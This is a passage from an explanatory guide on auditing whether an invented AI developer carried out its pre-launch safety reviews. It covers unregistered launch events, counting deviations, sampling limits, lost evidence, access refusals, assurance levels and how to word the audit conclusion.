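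A launch can be missing from the register although the reviewers examined it on time, or because they examined it late, somebody wrongly exempted it, or nobody reviewed it. The auditor traces the three events left unexplained after the reconciliation and then classifies all 8:

| Event | What the auditor finds | Case | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sends a homework product's questions to a business model | Reviewers signed a week before, but a coordinator filed the report under another entry | Reviewed but not recorded | No |
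| Compressed version, first used on December 29 | Approval on January 5 | Reviewed late | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version for a retailer, first used on June 2 | Approval by email on June 20; nobody opened an entry | Reviewed late | Yes |
| Looser filter for one large customer | The team exempted it because it affected nobody else | Wrongly judged exempt | Yes |
| Prompt edit that deleted an instruction to refuse | An employee filed it as a spelling correction | Wrongly judged exempt | Yes |
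| March deployment in the code-writing tool | No review and no exemption | Never reviewed | Yes |
| Web browsing tool added during a move to new chips | Engineers treated it as a hardware change and asked nobody | Never reviewed | Yes |
| Version that got 1 percent of traffic in August | The team says a reviewer approved it by chat, but the messages are gone | Treated as never reviewed | Yes |

A misfiled review, like the one for the homework product, can still cause harm. If the developer later found a flaw in its model for businesses, someone checking the register would not learn that teenagers were using the model.

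Late reviews deserve a close reading because withdrawing a model is awkward once people are using it, and the reviewers may feel they have to approve it. The auditor checks whether the reviewers asked for changes and what users received before the review was finished.

A wrong exemption is a failure of two controls, because someone accepted an invalid reason and the launch went ahead without a review. The auditor counts one failure among the exemption decisions and one among the launches, and checks the same person's other exemptions.

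If an unreviewed model is still running, the auditor tells the developer immediately instead of waiting for the final report. A review at that point may reduce the risk, but the launch remains a deviation because the approval came after first exposure.

### Why the auditor doesn't sample the 8

AUASB's *ASAE 3150 Assurance Engagements on Controls*, an Australian standard, defines a population as the "entire set of instances of a particular control". Read literally, this definition would exclude a launch that nobody reviewed, because the control never operated. The auditor therefore counts the launches that needed a review, so all 8 belong to the population of 48.

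The auditor should not pool the missing events with the others and sample from the combined list. In a random sample of 26 from all 48 events, each missing event would have a 46 percent chance of being left out. The sample would include, on average, about 4 of the 7 deviations, so the auditor would be estimating the number of deviations despite already knowing it.

The deviation rate for the year is also at least 7 in 48, or about 15 percent, even if the other 41 launches had no deviations. At 90 percent confidence, the samples allow for up to 3 more deviations among the registered launches, so the total for the known launches is between 7 and 10.

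The auditor can't extrapolate from the 8 to the other 40 either. A launch can be missing from the register because it skipped review, so a high failure rate among missing events is unsurprising.

After learning of the 8 missing events, the developer may add them to the register, which would then have 48 entries and look complete. The auditor therefore reports on the copy made before the search, which had 40 of the 48 known events. Adding the missing events is sensible, but it doesn't change the test result.

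### Items that cannot be tested

The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved the August version, so it counts as a deviation unless other evidence shows that someone did. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021) and the international standard ISA 530 both include this rule for items an auditor cannot test, and ASA 530 gives lost documents as an example.

Without this rule, a company would do better to lose a file that would fail than to keep it. Under the rule, one lost file among the 9 sampled minor updates would raise the limit for that group from 3 deviations to 6, just as a failed file would.

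The auditor first looks for other evidence. For the August version, the computing records show that somebody ran two safety tests on the snapshot before the rollout. This supports part of the team's account, but nothing shows that anyone with authority approved the launch, so the event remains a deviation.

If the test doesn't apply to a selected item, the auditor replaces it with another. AUASB gives the example of a properly voided check. Likewise, the auditor would replace a selected register entry for a model that the developer canceled before anyone used it.

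Under the PCAOB's slightly softer version, auditors should "ordinarily" count such items as deviations and consider why they could not test them. The reason can matter more than the item. A chat system that deletes everything after 90 days suggests a poor retention policy, but if a manager deleted the messages after the audit began, the auditor would have reason to doubt that manager's other evidence.

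The rule works only for items the auditor can name. If a whole log is missing, nobody knows how many launches it contained, so the auditor can't count them as deviations and has to limit the conclusion instead.

### When the auditor cannot show completeness

Under ISAE (UK) 3000, the FRC's standard for assurance work outside financial audits, an auditor who lacks evidence that the list is complete should first try other procedures. If that isn't practicable, the evidence is insufficient, even if the auditor has seen no sign of anything wrong. The auditor must then qualify the conclusion, state that they cannot reach one, or withdraw where the law allows.

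Suppose the developer had kept its serving configuration history only from July onward. The auditor could look for backups, cloud bills, archived model lists or answers that an outside monitor had saved. If these did not fill the gap, the auditor could limit the conclusion about completeness to July through December. But the auditor would still have to report the March deployment if they had learned of it some other way, because the FRC requires a report to describe both the limit on the work and any material failure the auditor knows about.

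When a company refuses access, the auditor should start by asking it to reconsider. Masomo Msingi's *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* reproduces the international rules for financial audits. Under those rules, if management won't lift a restriction likely to affect the opinion, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. Settling access in the contract is better. AUASB has the company acknowledge in advance that it must provide all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to the staff the auditor needs.

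The FRC says that a company's refusal to provide information is evidence. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification, and disputes to go to arbitration. For a launch list, the inference should be modest. A company may withhold its log of access to stored weights because it fears a leak, so the refusal doesn't show that the log contains a hidden launch. The auditor can still justifiably report that they could not establish that the list is complete, and name the withheld log.

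In the third situation, the company provides everything the auditor asks for but controls all the records. METR's pilot had a form of this problem because it relied on companies to identify their most capable models. Management can sign a statement that the list is complete, and the FRC requires a written statement that the auditor has received all relevant information. But these statements can't replace evidence that should be available, and they don't reduce the auditor's other work. The auditor can run the queries in person and get bills directly from cloud providers. If the people who launch models can also edit every available record, the auditor should say that the conclusion covers only the launches in those records.

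The choice between a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer depends on how much could be missing. Under IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, the South African regulator's text of the international standard, a qualified opinion is appropriate if undetected errors could be material but not pervasive. AUASB treats a failure as pervasive if it isn't confined to particular controls or areas of activity, or if it affects a substantial proportion of the controls under examination. A missing history for one internal tool would normally lead to a qualified conclusion. If the developer withheld the serving configuration history for the whole year and nothing could replace it, the auditor should disclaim any conclusion about completeness. The auditor could still report what the 26 review files contained, if the report said clearly that the developer had chosen the list.

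### What each level of access supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link what an auditor may claim to the access the auditor has. The paper states what an audit at each level can and cannot detect. The last column applies this to a list of launches.

| Level | Typical access | Undisclosed systems, according to the paper | Defensible claim about the list |
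|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with one system and limited internal information | Cannot detect them | The company says it made these launches |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, computing records and staff interviews | Cannot detect undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems | The records examined contain these launches |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Can detect major undisclosed training runs if the computing records are adequate | Monitoring found no other major launches |
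| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, including tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Can detect small hidden runs and shadow systems with their safeguards removed | No other launches, even allowing for attempts to deceive, within the limits of the checks |

The invented developer's audit is closest to AAL-2, where the auditor assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The audit found the March deployment, which the engineers had not tried to hide. This doesn't contradict the table, because the paper's warning is about systems that an audit of this kind can't be relied on to reveal.

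AAL-3 would not rule out every kind of missing launch. The paper's sample conclusion for that level rules out only undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A new system prompt needs no training run, so computing records would not reveal it, and the auditor would depend on continuous monitoring of deployments.

The paper, published in January 2026, says AAL-3 is possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment in both. It roughly estimates that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that the two higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. For now, the available methods can't support an auditor's claim that a company has no undisclosed models.

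### Two conclusions for the invented developer

An auditor who had worked only from the register might write:

> The developer reviewed all its AI launches for safety before release this year. All 40 had an authorized approval, and we found no deviations in the 26 files we read in full.

The second sentence is accurate for the registered launches. The first is false, and a reader could not discover that from the text. The auditor who searched the other records could write:

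> The developer's launch review did not operate as prescribed between January 1 and December 31. We counted a change as a launch event if, compared with the last reviewed version, it gave users or staff unreviewed weights, weaker safeguards, or new tools or permissions, or opened the model to a new kind of user. We dated events by first exposure. We compared the year's register with the serving configuration history and with records of access, internal tools and computing use, and found 48 launch events, 8 of them missing from the register. Of the 8, reviewers approved 1 on time and 2 late, and did not review 4. The developer could not show that anyone approved the remaining one. All 40 registered launches had an authorized approval dated before first exposure. We read 26 of their files in full and found no deviations. These files covered all 4 new frontier models, all 6 internal deployments,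 and random samples of 7 of the 10 modified versions and 9 of the 20 minor updates. With 90 percent confidence for each sampled group, no more than 1 modified version and no more than 3 minor updates deviated. We did not examine training runs, and we report separately on exemption decisions. We may have missed launches that left no trace in these records or that staff concealed. We express no view on future launches.

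An adverse conclusion is easier to defend than one that opens by saying the review operated as prescribed "except for" seven launches. The FRC reserves the "except for" form for problems that are not both material and pervasive, but the failures here involve internal use, customer versions, filters, prompts and tools. That form would also set aside the launches that got past the review, which are the ones the auditor was looking for.

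The conclusion needs to state the period it covers because the safety review may have changed since then. AUASB distinguishes a conclusion about how controls were designed or set up on one date from a conclusion about whether they worked throughout a period, and only the second fits this audit. A conclusion about a process normally does not cover whether the process will keep working.

Without the inclusion rule, many readers would take "launch" to mean a public release and would not count the March deployment. The FRC requires a report to identify the criteria and rejects vague descriptions such as "in substantial compliance". Illinois will require auditors to say whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, so an auditor there should explain which departures from the framework would change that conclusion.

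Readers can see from the names of the records where the auditor looked. Someone who knows that the developer also runs models on a partner's servers can see that the search didn't cover those servers. Readers also need to know that 8 of the 48 events, a sixth of the total, were missing from the register and had to be found elsewhere, so that they can judge how far to trust it.

When describing the tests, the auditor separates checks made on every registered launch from conclusions inferred by stratum. Otherwise, a reader might not realize that nobody read 14 of the files in full.

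The exclusions have to be specific. Brundage and colleagues want reports to give the reason for each one, including denial of access. If the developer refused to provide its log of access to stored weights, the last paragraph would have to name the log and the months it covered, and say that the developer refused to share it. A general remark that every audit has limitations would not tell readers that the company had withheld a record.
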